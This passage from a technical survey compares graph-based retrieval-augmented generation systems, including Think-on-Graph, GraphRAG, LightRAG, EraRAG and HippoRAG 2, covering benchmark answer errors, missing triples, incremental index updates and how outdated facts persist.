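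SubgraphRAG's search is fast. Scoring took 6 seconds on WebQSP and 12 on ComplexWebQuestions, apparently for the whole test set. RoG, which uses a fine-tuned language model to plan paths, took 948 and 2,327 seconds. These times exclude fetching triples from the graph and writing the answers. Li and colleagues did not time Think-on-Graph, but its many calls to the language model must add considerable time. Sun and colleagues estimate that a search using all 22 calls takes about 21 times longer than asking the model without a graph.

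SubgraphRAG loses some generality because its network must be trained on questions with known answers. With GPT-4o and 100 triples, it scored 66.7% on ComplexWebQuestions when the network was trained on that dataset, but 54.9% when the network was trained on WebQSP. Passing 500 triples raised the lower score to 63.0%. Think-on-Graph needs no training, so it may suit a new graph that has no training questions yet.

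The two sets also overlap. More than half of WebQSP's test questions, or variants of them, appear in ComplexWebQuestions' training data, and the reverse is also true. Any system trained on both has therefore seen many of the test questions or variants of them. For this reason, Li and colleagues retrained RoG on each set separately, and its WebQSP score fell from 86.7% to 82.2%.

### An audit of the answers

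A more basic problem is that many of the reference answers are wrong. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 datasets by hand, with two annotators for each question. They judged only 52% of the sampled WebQSP answers and 49.3% of the sampled ComplexWebQuestions answers to be correct. The WebQSP sample had 100 questions, so the true figure could be about ten points higher or lower, but even 62% would be poor.

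Some answers were never right, such as "2005" for where Andy Murray started playing tennis. Others leave out valid alternatives, or belong to questions too vague to have one answer, such as what George Wilson does for a living. Others are out of date, such as Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, for "Who is the president of Peru now?" The audit doesn't give the share of errors that come from outdated answers.

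Systems can still score around 90% on WebQSP, probably because the reference answers and the graph come from the same outdated source. A search of Freebase finds Humala, which counts as correct. A system with an up-to-date graph would name the current president and be marked wrong. A high score on these sets therefore shows that a system can find what its graph contains, but is weak evidence that the answers are true today. When Sun and colleagues replaced Freebase with Wikidata, Think-on-Graph's score on a WebQSP sample fell from 76.2% to 68.6%. They attribute the drop to Wikidata's size and to the questions having been written for Freebase.

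Zhang and colleagues built a replacement, KGQAGen-10k, with 10,787 questions over Wikidata. As in SPINACH, each question comes with a query that anyone can rerun, and 96.3% of a sample of 300 answers were correct. The scoring also accepts answers that match the reference in meaning but not in wording. GPT-4o alone answered 54.2% of the test questions correctly. With Think-on-Graph it answered 59.9%, and when given exactly the triples each question needed, it answered 84.9%. Think-on-Graph thus gained less than a fifth of what perfect retrieval would have added, because its search usually failed to supply facts that the model could have used.

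### Correcting a triple corrects the answer

Think-on-Graph gives each answer with the path that led to it, so a user who notices a wrong answer can look for the triple responsible. Sun and colleagues demonstrate this with a question about the spring training stadium of the Philadelphia Phillies, a baseball team. The system answered "Bright House Field", an old name, and the path showed that it came from the triple (Philadelphia Phillies, arena stadium, Bright House Field). After the triple was changed to the newer name, Spectrum Field, the system gave that name instead. The correction would also help with every other question whose path uses that triple.

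This is a single worked example, and Sun and colleagues did not measure how often such corrections succeed. It also shows how a graph can make an answer worse. Without the graph, the model had avoided the old name and answered "Spectrum Field". Even the correction was out of date, since the stadium had become BayCare Ballpark in 2021, the name Microsoft's Bing gave in the same comparison. Tracing a path shows where an answer came from, but someone still has to know the right value to correct it.

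### When the graph lacks a fact

The standard question sets are designed for graphs that contain every triple needed for an answer, but real graphs have gaps. Xu and colleagues measured the effect of missing triples by deleting some from the correct path for 1,000 questions from each set. They deleted each triple on the path with a probability of 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, and whenever they deleted one, they also deleted any other link between the same two entities.

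Even moderate gaps in the graph make multi-hop questions much harder to answer, because one missing triple breaks the path. If each triple independently has a 40% chance of being absent, all three triples connecting Orla Labs to Peru are present only 0.6³ of the time, or about 22%.

Xu and colleagues' own system, Generate-on-Graph, has the model supply missing triples from memory. The model alternates between working out what it needs next, searching the graph around an entity, and generating a triple when the search finds nothing suitable. In their example, the task is to find the time zone of Apple's headquarters. The graph places the headquarters in Cupertino but has no time zone for the city. The model reads related triples, such as one placing Cupertino in California, and generates (Cupertino, timezone, Pacific Standard Time). It repeats the generation step several times, then checks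 which of the generated triples seem most likely to be correct.

The scores on ComplexWebQuestions with GPT-3.5 were:

| Chance that a needed triple was deleted | Think-on-Graph | Generate-on-Graph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 55.7% |
| 20% | 40.5% | 44.9% |
| 40% | 37.9% | 44.3% |
| 60% | 33.7% | 36.2% |
| 80% | 31.4% | 34.4% |

GPT-3.5 scored 38.8% without a graph when it reasoned step by step. Think-on-Graph was therefore no better than the model alone when the chance of deletion was 40%, and clearly worse when it was higher, even though it falls back on the model's knowledge when its search fails. This is probably because the model often accepts an unhelpful path. Writing queries is even more fragile. ChatKBQA, which uses a model trained to write them, fell from 76.5% to 39.3% at the same 40% chance of deletion.

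Generate-on-Graph did better than Think-on-Graph throughout, but most of its advantage seems to come from its more thorough search. With Qwen1.5-72B and a 40% chance of deletion, it scored 50.6%, against 48.6% when it could not generate triples. With GPT-4, a complete graph raised its score by 19.6 points over no graph, but the graph with gaps raised it by only 4.8, so filling in facts from memory did not make up for most of the benefit lost to the gaps.

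It also brings back the problem of outdated facts, which the graph was meant to solve. If an editor retires the triple for a real company's former chief executive before anyone has entered the successor, the model may fill the gap with the old name. The same model does the checking, so it may not catch the error. Generated triples are safer for facts that rarely change, such as the country a city is in, and a system should at least label them to distinguish them from facts in the graph.

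The cautious alternative is to decline to answer. SubgraphRAG's prompt allows this, and with Llama 3.1 8B, the model refused 7% of questions from ComplexWebQuestions when the graph contained an answer and 29% when it did not. It still answered about seven in ten of the questions with no answer in the graph.

### Training the search by trial and error

Think-on-Graph relies on a general model that has not been trained to search graphs. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents KG-R1, a system that uses reinforcement learning to train a single small model, Qwen2.5-3B, both to search the graph and to answer the question. The model attempts the task many times, and training makes the more successful behavior more likely.

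The model has four actions, each covering one link. Two list the relations that leave or enter an entity, and two list the entities at the other end of a given relation. For Orla Labs, it could list the outgoing relations, find "chief executive", and then request the entity at the other end. Checking the relations before every step would take six actions for the whole question. The main experiments allowed only five turns, so the model would have to guess at least one relation's name, such as "country". A wrong guess returns an error message and uses up a turn.

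Training rewards the model at two levels. Each turn earns a reward if the model writes its action in the right format and the action retrieves something valid. The whole attempt earns a reward if the final answer is correct, and another if a correct answer appeared anywhere in the retrieved material. That last reward probably matters a good deal, since otherwise the model could earn just as much by recalling an answer as by finding it. For each question the model makes several attempts, and the training compares every turn with the average over all of them:

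`advantage = (turn reward + λ × attempt reward − average) / spread`

Here λ sets how much the outcome of the whole attempt counts, and the spread is the standard deviation. Training makes turns with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely.

KG-R1 was more accurate than earlier systems that used much larger models, and it generated less text per question. It also kept its accuracy on graphs it had not seen in training, with no change to the model or its prompt. This is plausible because the four actions work on any graph with directed links, and the model mostly learns how to search. An operator can therefore change a triple, or replace the whole graph, without retraining the model. But the training questions came from WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions, so training sometimes rewarded answers as outdated as Humala's presidency.

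## Building a graph from documents and summarising it: Microsoft's GraphRAG

Think-on-Graph and SubgraphRAG need a graph that already exists, but many organisations have only documents. Microsoft's GraphRAG has a language model build the graph from the documents. A program then sorts the graph into groups of closely related entities, and the model writes a summary of each group. To answer a question, the model mostly reads these summaries rather than the graph itself.

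*From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) presents GraphRAG as a method for answering questions about a whole collection of documents, such as "What are the main themes in the dataset?" Plain text retrieval does poorly on these questions because no single passage contains the answer. It fetches a handful of passages that resemble the question, and the model may then present a summary of those passages as a summary of the whole collection. Having the model read the entire collection for every question would be more thorough but takes a lot of computation, so GraphRAG does much of that reading once, in advance.

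### From documents to summaries

Indexing has five steps:

1. A program splits the documents into passages of 600 tokens, with an overlap of 100.
2. A model lists the important entities in each passage and the relations between them, and writes a short description of each. It can also list claims, such as dated events.
3. The program merges the results. Entities with exactly the same name become one node, and repeated mentions of a relation between the same two entities become one link, with a weight equal to the number of mentions. A model condenses the collected descriptions of each node into one, and does the same for each link.
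4. The Leiden algorithm divides the graph into communities, then divides each community into smaller ones until it can split them no further.
5. A model writes a summary of each community, starting with the smallest.

In one test, GPT-4 extracted almost twice as many entity references from 600-token passages as from 2,400-token ones. Asking the model to look again for anything it missed makes up for much of the difference but requires extra calls.

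Exact name matching turns "Orla Labs" and "Orla Labs Inc." into two nodes. Edge and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because duplicates usually end up in the same community and so in the same summary. That is reasonable for questions about themes, but duplicates are riskier when a fact changes, because the new value may reach only one of the two nodes.

Unlike the triples in earlier sections, the links each have a written description and a strength score, but no fixed label such as "chief executive". A program therefore can't, for example, look up a company's current chief executive, or detect that the graph lists two when there should be one.

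Leiden looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them. A common measure of this is modularity:

`modularity = Σ [ inside ÷ m − (ends ÷ 2m)² ]`

The sum runs over the groups, and m is the number of links in the graph. For each group, "inside" is the number of links within it, and "ends" is the number of link ends attached to its members. The squared term is the share of links that would fall inside the group by chance.

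Every entity belongs to exactly one community at each level. The graph for one of Edge and colleagues' test collections had 8,564 entities, grouped into 34 communities at the top level and 1,310 at the lowest.

The model can read only a limited amount of text when it writes each summary (8,000 tokens in the experiments). For the smallest communities, the program adds descriptions until it reaches this limit, starting with the best-connected entities. For larger communities, it replaces detailed descriptions with summaries of the smaller communities inside them until everything fits. This process can easily leave out a minor fact, such as who runs a small company.

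To answer a question, the program shuffles all the summaries from one level and divides them into batches. The model writes a partial answer from each batch and scores how helpful it is from 0 to 100. The program discards the answers that score 0 and puts the highest-scoring ones into a prompt that the model uses to write the final answer.

### The original evaluation

Edge and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4 Turbo on transcripts of a Microsoft technology podcast (about 1 million tokens) and news articles from 2013 to 2023 (about 1.7 million). For each collection, they had a model generate five kinds of user, five tasks for each user and five questions for each task, which gave 125 questions per collection. The model worked from a short description of the collection, so the questions did not favour particular passages. One question was how the podcast's guests see the effect of privacy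 laws on technology.

Such questions have no reference answers, so a language model compared pairs of answers on comprehensiveness, diversity of perspectives, directness and "empowerment", meaning how well an answer helps the reader reach an informed judgment. It made each comparison five times, and a tie counted as half a win. The table shows how often each method beat plain text retrieval on comprehensiveness, and how many tokens of summaries or source text each method processes per question.

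| What the model reads | Podcast: tokens | Podcast: wins | News: tokens | News: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-level summaries | 26,657 | 72% | 39,770 | 72% |
| Second-level summaries | 225,756 | 75% | 352,641 | 75% |
| Third-level summaries | 565,720 | 78% | 980,898 | 79% |
| Lowest-level summaries | 746,100 | 79% | 1,140,266 | 79% |
| All the source text, with no graph | 1,014,611 | 83% | 1,707,694 | 80% |

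GraphRAG also won on diversity, with win rates of 75% to 81% on the podcast and 62% to 71% on the news. Plain text retrieval gave more direct answers, as Edge and colleagues expected, and neither method was clearly better on empowerment. When asked which public figures appear repeatedly in the entertainment articles, plain text retrieval named four, including Taylor Swift, while GraphRAG gave a much longer list covering film, music, sport and other fields. The judge rated the longer list better on every criterion except directness.

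A judge biased toward long answers would produce similar results, a problem that later re-evaluations examined. Edge and colleagues partly checked for this by counting the distinct factual claims in each answer. GraphRAG's answers averaged 32 to 34 claims, against 25 to 27 for plain text retrieval, but the count doesn't measure whether the claims were true.

The last row of the table matters most for judging the graph, because it shows a method that reads all the source text in batches without one. Against plain text retrieval, this method did at least as well as any level of GraphRAG's summaries. In direct comparisons, GraphRAG's best level beat it on comprehensiveness 57% of the time on the podcast and 64% on the news, but the two did not differ significantly in number of claims. Most of the improvement over plain text retrieval therefore seems to come from covering the whole collection,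 with or without a graph.

The graph clearly reduces how much text the model has to read. The top-level summaries contain less than 3% as many tokens as the source text, though still more than three times the 8,000 available to plain text retrieval. The lowest-level summaries are only about a quarter to a third shorter than the source text. GraphRAG also has to build its index first, which took 281 minutes for the podcast.

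### What one new article changes

Suppose the collection already covers Orla Labs, and a new article reports that Tomas Lind is its chief executive. Adding this fact to a graph database takes one write, but in GraphRAG the change affects three layers.

The first is the descriptions. The model extracts a new link between Orla Labs and Lind and a new description of the company. It must then condense that description and the older ones that name Dana Reyes into one. If the article says that Lind replaced her, the merged description may call Reyes the former chief executive. If the article names only Lind, the merged description may list both as chief executive. Either way, the old link between Orla Labs and Reyes keeps its description, because the new article adds nothing to it.

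Community membership can change too. In the five-triple example, Orla Labs, Reyes, Lima and Peru form one community, and Lind, Oslo and Norway form another. The new link joins them into a single chain with Orla Labs in the middle. Grouping the company with Lind now gives exactly the same modularity as grouping it with Reyes:

`5/6 − (7/12)² − (5/12)² ≈ 0.32`

The algorithm could choose either group. Without the outdated link, the company would clearly belong with Lind, so an old fact can affect the grouping as well as the text.

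Finally, every summary that draws on the changed descriptions is out of date. With four levels, the model may have to rewrite up to four summaries for Orla Labs alone, and more if the company moves to another community, because the community it left also needs a new summary. Until the model rewrites them all, the system can give different answers depending on which level it reads.

### Ways to avoid a full rebuild

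The simplest response is to rebuild everything. According to *Position* (2026), most systems of this kind still do so even for small changes. Guo, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *LightRAG*, estimated the cost for a collection of legal textbooks on which GraphRAG had produced 1,399 communities. If the collection doubled in size, the model would have to write summaries for both halves, at about 5,000 tokens each:

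`1,399 × 2 × 5,000 ≈ 14 million tokens`

This estimate comes from the developers of a competing system and excludes the tokens needed to extract entities from the new text. By the same reckoning, rewriting all the original summaries because of one article would take about 7 million tokens.

Microsoft's software avoids part of this work by storing the model's earlier responses, so it doesn't extract entities from old documents again, according to its developers' GitHub page *Incremental indexing (adding new content)*. It still had to recreate the graph, regroup it and summarise the communities. *Moving to GraphRAG 1.0*, a Microsoft post from December 2024, announced a separate update command that works out what is new and merges it into the existing index.

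LightRAG has less to update because it has no communities, as *Addressing accuracy and hallucination of LLMs in Alzheimer's disease research* (2025) points out. It extracts entities and relations from a new document in the usual way, then takes the union of the old and new graphs:

`new graph = (old nodes ∪ added nodes, old links ∪ added links)`

When a question arrives, a model picks out specific keywords, which the program matches to entities, and broad ones, which it matches to relations. The program then adds the neighbours of those entities and relations. Adding the Orla Labs article to the graph takes one round of extraction, a merge, and new descriptions where names match.

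LightRAG, which drops the summaries, did about as well as GraphRAG in Guo and colleagues' own test of 125 questions on each of four textbook collections. GPT-4o-mini rated LightRAG's answer better overall in 50% to 55% of comparisons, so the summaries may not have been worth producing for these questions.

EraRAG keeps a hierarchy of summaries but groups passages instead of entities, so it needs no extracted relations. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *EraRAG*, designed its grouping so that old passages mostly stay where they are when new ones arrive. The program draws a fixed set of random planes through the space of embeddings and records which side of each plane a passage lies on:

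`code(v) = [sign(v · h₁), …, sign(v · hₖ)]`

Here v is the passage's embedding and each h defines one plane. Passages with the same code go into the same group. The program merges groups that are too small and splits those that are too large. A model then summarises each group, and the process repeats on the summaries to form the next layer.

Because the program keeps the planes, it can compute a new passage's code without recomputing the others. Only the group that receives the passage, and any group that merges or splits as a result, needs a new summary. The program deletes the old summary and treats the new one as an addition to the layer above, where it repeats the same steps. In the test, EraRAG started with half of a collection and added the rest in ten equal parts. Across three collections, it used up to 57.6% fewer tokens and up to 77.5% less time than RAPTOR, an earlier system that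 builds similar summaries but had to start over after each addition. The savings over GraphRAG were larger, even though the timing excluded GraphRAG's community detection.

Similar passages do not always share a group. If the angle between two embeddings is θ, in radians, the chance that their codes match on all k planes is:

`(1 − θ/π)ᵏ`

(Zhang and colleagues give a different formula for one plane, (1 + cos θ)/2, but this is the standard result.) The contradicting statements in Yadav's experiment had an average similarity of 0.81, which corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees. With ten planes, such a pair would get the same code only about 11% of the time. Merging small groups raises the chance that the two are grouped together, but the articles about Reyes and Lind could still end up under different summaries, each naming a different chief executive.

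Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Context-Aware and Relation-Aware Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a less computationally demanding system, HyGRAG, which groups passages and entities into communities and summarises these in layers. When new text is added, a model summarises it, and HyGRAG compares that summary with those of the existing communities, starting at the lowest layer. It attaches the text to the most similar community if the similarity is above a set threshold, and otherwise tries the next layer up. The model then rewrites the summary of that community and of each one above it.

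Answers from collections that grew this way were about 1% to 2% worse than answers from collections indexed all at once, and the loss was smaller when more of the text was there from the start. Outdated summaries are a bigger risk when a fact changes, because each new text joins only one community. An article about Lind's appointment might join a community about Orla Labs, while another community's summary of Reyes's career still describes her as the company's chief executive. HyGRAG links the new entities to related ones in other communities, but it doesn't rewrite those communities' summaries.

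Microsoft's *LazyGraphRAG*, announced in November 2024, waits until someone asks a question before summarising anything. It indexes documents by using ordinary language-processing software to find noun phrases and record which ones occur together, then grouping the phrases into communities. A model splits each question into three to five narrower ones. The program ranks passages by their similarity to these narrower questions and ranks communities by their best passages. A model then checks passages for relevance, community by community, until it reaches a set limit. It extracts the relevant claims and writes the answer from them.

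According to Microsoft, indexing with LazyGraphRAG costs the same as for plain text retrieval and 0.1% as much as for full GraphRAG. In a test with 5,590 news articles and 100 generated questions, half of them about the whole collection, LazyGraphRAG roughly matched GraphRAG's answers to those broad questions at less than 1/700 of the cost per question. With a larger budget, equal to 4% of GraphRAG's cost per question, it beat every other method in the test. Microsoft ran the comparison itself, again with a language model as judge.

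This is probably the most attractive of the designs for a collection that changes daily, because it has no stored summaries to go out of date. But the model has to repeat its reading for each question. Microsoft also notes that stored summaries are useful in their own right, as reports people can read and share.

### Old claims usually stay

All of these methods make it cheaper to add the article about Lind. Whether the claim about Reyes disappears is a separate matter:

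| Method | What an update replaces | What happens to the old claim |
|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, full rebuild | The whole index | It returns if the old article is still in the collection |
| GraphRAG, update command | Whatever the merge affects | The old entities and links stay |
| LightRAG | Descriptions of entities that match | The old link stays beside the new one |
| EraRAG | Summaries of the affected groups | The old passage stays and can feed the new summary |
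| HyGRAG | Summaries above the new text | The old passage and links stay |
| LazyGraphRAG | The index of noun phrases | The old passage stays and can reach the model |

Guo and colleagues present keeping old data as an advantage, since it "remains accessible", and expect the merge to cause no conflicts. It should cause none when new documents cover new topics. But when a new document contradicts an old one, the union contains both links, and nothing in the merge marks either as current. Their account of updating covers only additions. The project's page, GitLink's *LightRAG*, lists new features up to July 2026, so the current version may handle removal differently.

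On GitHub, Microsoft's developers limited the planned update feature to adding content, postponing removal and leaving out manual editing of the graph. The November 2024 release notes, *github microsoft/graphrag v0.4.0*, list a step that identifies deleted input files. But the documentation hosted by Mintlify says the update command preserves existing entities and relations while adding new ones, and doesn't mention removing facts whose source has been deleted. Microsoft is unlikely to add this soon, because its *GraphRAG* project page now describes the software as largely in maintenance mode, with no new features planned.

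The experiments give little idea of how often old values reach the user. Zhang and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues both indexed part of a fixed collection and then added the rest. The added text supplied missing information, but the tests were not designed to make it contradict what was already there. Good accuracy afterwards shows that a system can find new material, but not that it avoids outdated facts. Poikarayil and colleagues found that small models gave outdated facts even when numbers showed which statement was newer, and a merged description may not include such numbers.

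Some graph software handles deletion more carefully. FalkorDB's *incremental updates* documentation describes giving each document a permanent identifier. When a document changes, the program reprocesses it under the same identifier and removes "orphans", presumably the entities and links that no remaining document supports. This works well if someone corrects a company profile that named Reyes. It doesn't help when a separate news article reports a change of leadership, because the older article is still a valid document that correctly reported who ran the company at the time.

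Deleting the older article before a rebuild would remove the conflict, but also the history. Keeping both articles works only if the system records when each claim was true, for example with dates on the links. Without such dates, an operator can only instruct the model to include the date of each claim in the descriptions it writes, and later rounds of summarising may drop it. *Graph-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bonifati, Fang and colleagues, 2026) still lists keeping such graphs up to date without losing retrieval quality as an open problem.

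## Using a graph to rank passages: HippoRAG 2

HippoRAG 2 uses its graph only to decide which passages to fetch. As in GraphRAG, a language model extracts the graph from the documents, but the model that answers the question reads the original passages instead of summaries. An extraction error can therefore move a useful passage down the ranking but can't change the passage's wording.

### The first HippoRAG

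Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2024) based *HippoRAG* on a theory of human memory in which the hippocampus holds an index to memories stored elsewhere in the brain. Their example is a search for a Stanford professor who studies Alzheimer's disease. If no passage mentions both, plain text retrieval may struggle to find the right person among thousands of passages about one or the other. In a graph, the professor's node is linked to both Stanford and Alzheimer's.

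GPT-3.5 extracted triples from each passage in advance. When a question arrived, the model picked out its named entities, and the program matched each one to the most similar node in the graph. It then ran Personalized PageRank, an algorithm that scored every node by how well it connected to those matched nodes. A passage's score was the sum of the scores of the phrases in it.

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of multi-hop questions, HippoRAG's top five results contained 89.1% of the needed passages, against 68.2% for the best plain text method tested. On HotpotQA, an easier set, it did slightly worse than plain text retrieval (77.7% against 79.3%). HippoRAG started only from the names in a question, so it ignored the rest, such as whether the question concerned a person's birthplace or job.

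### From the question to the starting nodes

Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *From RAG to Memory*, redesigned the system to use more of the question and more of the text. Indexing now has three steps:

1. A language model extracts triples from each passage. There is no schema, so a subject or object can be any phrase.
2. The program compares the phrases' embeddings and adds a synonym link between any two whose similarity is above 0.8.
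3. The program adds a node for each passage and links it to every phrase extracted from it.

The synonym links would probably connect "Orla Labs" to "Orla Labs Inc.", which GraphRAG leaves as separate nodes. The graph for one collection of 11,656 passages had eight synonym links for every extracted relation, so many of the synonym links probably join similar phrases with different meanings.

A search has four steps:

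1. The program embeds the whole question and finds the five triples most similar to it.
2. A language model discards the triples that are irrelevant to the question. If none are left, the system falls back on plain text retrieval.
3. Up to five phrases from the remaining triples become starting nodes, weighted by how well their triples matched the question. Every passage also becomes a starting node, with a weight of 0.05 times its similarity to the question.
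4. The program runs Personalized PageRank from these nodes and gives the highest-scoring passages to the model.

Gutiérrez and colleagues give the example question "What county is Erik Hort's birthplace a part of?" The five closest triples included Hort's nationality and date of birth. The model kept only the two about his birthplace, which named Montebello and New York. This made Montebello a starting node, although the question doesn't mention it. The passage about Montebello, which names Rockland County, ranked third. Plain text retrieval ranked a passage about the English county of Hertfordshire third.

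### Personalized PageRank on the Orla Labs graph

Imagine a walker moving through the graph. At each step, the walker either follows a random link or jumps back to one of the starting nodes. A node's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run. To compute it, the program repeats this update until the scores settle:

`new score(v) = (1 − d) × reset(v) + d × Σ [ score(u) ÷ links(u) ]`

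- The sum runs over the neighbours u of node v.
- `reset(v)` is the probability that a jump lands on v. It is zero for any node that isn't a starting node, and the values add up to 1.
- `links(u)` is the number of links at u, so each node divides its score equally among its neighbours. If links have different weights, the shares follow the weights.
- d, the damping factor, is the probability of following a link instead of jumping back. HippoRAG 2 sets it to 0.5, so the walker has only a one in eight chance of following three links in a row.

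Suppose the original Orla Labs triples came from five passages:

1. "Dana Reyes is chief executive of Orla Labs."
2. "Dana Reyes was born in Lima."
3. "Lima is Peru's capital."
4. "Tomas Lind was born in Oslo."
5. "Oslo is Norway's capital."

The question is again "In which country was the head of Orla Labs born?" Passage 3 shares no words with it, and a text embedding gives little basis for ranking that passage above passage 5.

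Suppose the filter keeps the triple (Orla Labs, chief executive, Dana Reyes), so Orla Labs and Dana Reyes each start with a weight of 0.5. To show the effect of the graph alone, this example gives the passages no starting weight. It also omits synonym links, and the walker can follow every link in both directions.

Dana Reyes has four links: to Orla Labs, to Lima, and to passages 1 and 2. In the first round, each of these neighbours receives 0.5 × (0.5 ÷ 4) = 0.0625 from her. Passage 1 also receives 0.5 × (0.5 ÷ 2) = 0.125 from Orla Labs, which has only two links. Three rounds give:

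| Node | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orla Labs | 0.500 | 0.313 | 0.344 | 0.331 |
| Dana Reyes | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.398 | 0.389 |
| Lima | 0 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.067 |
| Peru | 0 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Passage 1 (Reyes's job) | 0 | 0.188 | 0.125 | 0.136 |
| Passage 2 (Reyes's birthplace) | 0 | 0.063 | 0.055 | 0.058 |
| Passage 3 (Lima and Peru) | 0 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
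| Passages 4 and 5, Lind, Oslo, Norway | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Passage 3 gets its first score in round 2, through Lima, and settles at about 0.011. Passage 5 stays at zero because no path leads to it from Orla Labs or Reyes, though in the real system its own starting weight would give it a small score. The three passages needed for the answer rank in the top three after a single search.

The example also shows two weaknesses. The walk splits Lima's score equally among its links, so if a thousand passages mentioned Lima, passage 3 would get very little. The walk also doesn't use the labels on the links, so if Reyes had once visited Cusco, the "visited" link would carry as much of her score as the "born in" link does.

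### Facts, multi-hop questions and long narratives

Gutiérrez and colleagues compared the systems on seven question sets, using Llama 3.3 70B to write the answers. Plain text retrieval used NV-Embed-v2, the strongest embedding model they tested. The scores are F1, which here measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the reference answer.

| Question set | Task | No retrieval | Plain text | GraphRAG | HippoRAG | HippoRAG 2 |
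|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | Single facts | 54.9 | 61.9 | 46.9 | 55.3 | 63.3 |
| PopQA | Single facts | 32.5 | 55.7 | 48.1 | 55.9 | 56.2 |
| MuSiQue | Multi-hop | 26.1 | 45.7 | 38.5 | 35.1 | 48.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Multi-hop | 42.8 | 61.5 | 58.6 | 71.8 | 71.0 |
| HotpotQA | Multi-hop | 47.3 | 75.3 | 68.6 | 63.5 | 75.5 |
| LV-Eval | Multi-hop | 6.0 | 9.8 | 11.2 | 8.4 | 12.9 |
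| NarrativeQA | Long narratives | 12.9 | 25.7 | 23.0 | 16.3 | 25.9 |
| All questions | | 38.4 | 57.0 | 49.6 | 53.1 | 59.8 |

HippoRAG 2 beat plain text retrieval on every dataset, but by a wide margin only on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions center on named entities and so suit a graph of entities. The gains were only 0.2 to 1.4 points on questions about single facts and long narratives, while GraphRAG and the first HippoRAG scored several points below plain text retrieval on NaturalQuestions and NarrativeQA. The NarrativeQA result comes from only 293 questions about ten long documents, and every system did poorly on them.

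The HippoRAG 2 paper's main claim is a 7% improvement on multi-hop tasks. This matches the gain in finding passages, where the share of needed passages in the top five rose by an average of 6.9 points across three of the multi-hop sets. The answers improved less, by about four points across the four sets.

The scores for rival graph systems call for some caution. GraphRAG is designed for questions about a whole collection, which none of these test sets cover. LightRAG averaged 6.6, far below the 38.4 the model scored without retrieval, so the setup probably didn't suit LightRAG.

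A later comparison found a less consistent advantage. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GAM-RAG*, tested HippoRAG 2 with a much smaller embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. HippoRAG 2 again did much better than plain text retrieval on 2WikiMultiHopQA (55.7% against 43.5%) but did worse on MuSiQue (24.8% against 29.6%). When they instead counted the answers that contained the reference answer, the MuSiQue result was nearly a tie (27.3% against 26.8%). Wang and colleagues were promoting a competing system, but their result may also reflect the smaller embedding model, which HippoRAG 2 uses to match a question to the right triples. In the original tests, HippoRAG 2 improved retrieval on MuSiQue by about five points with each of three large embedding models.

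### Which parts of the design matter

Gutiérrez and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the system and measured the share of needed passages in the top five, averaged over three multi-hop sets:

| Version | Needed passages found |
|---|---|
| Full system | 87.1% |
| No filtering of triples | 86.4% |
| No passage nodes | 81.0% |
| Start from the question's named entities | 74.6% |
| Start from the phrases most similar to the question | 59.6% |

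Matching the question to triples matters most. In the Orla Labs example, a search that starts from named entities can start only from the company. The matching triple adds Dana Reyes, who is one link closer to the answer. Passage nodes help most on MuSiQue, where removing them lowered the share from 74.7% to 63.7%. The filter adds little on average, although it requires a model call for every question.

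The filter also causes some of the failures. The researchers examined 100 searches that had missed at least one needed passage. Filtering raised the number of searches whose triples shared no phrase with the needed passages from 7 to 26, and it left 18 searches with no triples. For one question about the priest Bernhard Lichtenberg, the filter discarded all five triples, although every phrase in them appeared in the needed passages.

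A better model would probably filter more accurately, but that would not fix the ranking. In half of the 100 searches, at least half of the starting phrases appeared in the needed passages, yet PageRank still did not rank all of those passages in the top five.

### Does adding passages amount to continual learning?

Gutiérrez and colleagues describe HippoRAG 2 as a form of "non-parametric continual learning", in which a system keeps acquiring knowledge while the model's weights stay the same. In their lay summary for the ICML conference, they call it a step toward models that learn continuously without full retraining.

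Adding knowledge is simple. The model extracts triples from the new passage, and the program computes embeddings and adds the nodes and links. Extraction took about 1.1 seconds per passage with Llama 3.3 70B on four H100 processors. The program doesn't have to regroup communities or rewrite summaries, and the next search can use the new links because the ranking is computed afresh for each question. Indexing the MuSiQue collection took about a twelfth as many input tokens as GraphRAG, though plain text retrieval needs no extraction.

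There is less evidence that HippoRAG 2 can learn over time. In the February 2025 version of the paper, the researchers indexed each collection once and then asked all the questions. The scores above therefore show that the system can find and connect stored facts, but not how its accuracy changes as a collection grows or what happens when a new passage contradicts an old one.

The Orla Labs graph shows the problem with contradictions. Add a sixth passage, "Tomas Lind is chief executive of Orla Labs", and its triple. The company now sits in the middle of a symmetrical graph, with Reyes, Lima and Peru on one side and Lind, Oslo and Norway on the other. Both chief-executive triples match the question. The filter's prompt asks only for relevant facts, without mentioning dates, so the model will probably keep both. If Reyes and Lind start with equal weights, each passage about Lind's side gets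 exactly the same score as its counterpart on Reyes's side:

`score(passage 6) = score(passage 1)`
`score(passage 4) = score(passage 2)`
`score(passage 5) = score(passage 3)`

If the system passes on five passages, it has to leave out either Peru or Norway, and the graph gives no reason to prefer one. The choice would depend on small differences in the passages' similarity to the question, which are unrelated to which passage is newer. A real collection could favour the old answer more strongly, because a chief executive who served for ten years usually appears in many more articles than one appointed last week, and articles about the former could fill most of the five places.

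Keeping the old passage preserves the company's history, and the model may work out the order if the passages contain dates. Otherwise, old memories can override new observations because nothing marks them as expired, as Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works on AI agents with lasting memory. They also found that research focuses more on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or removing it.

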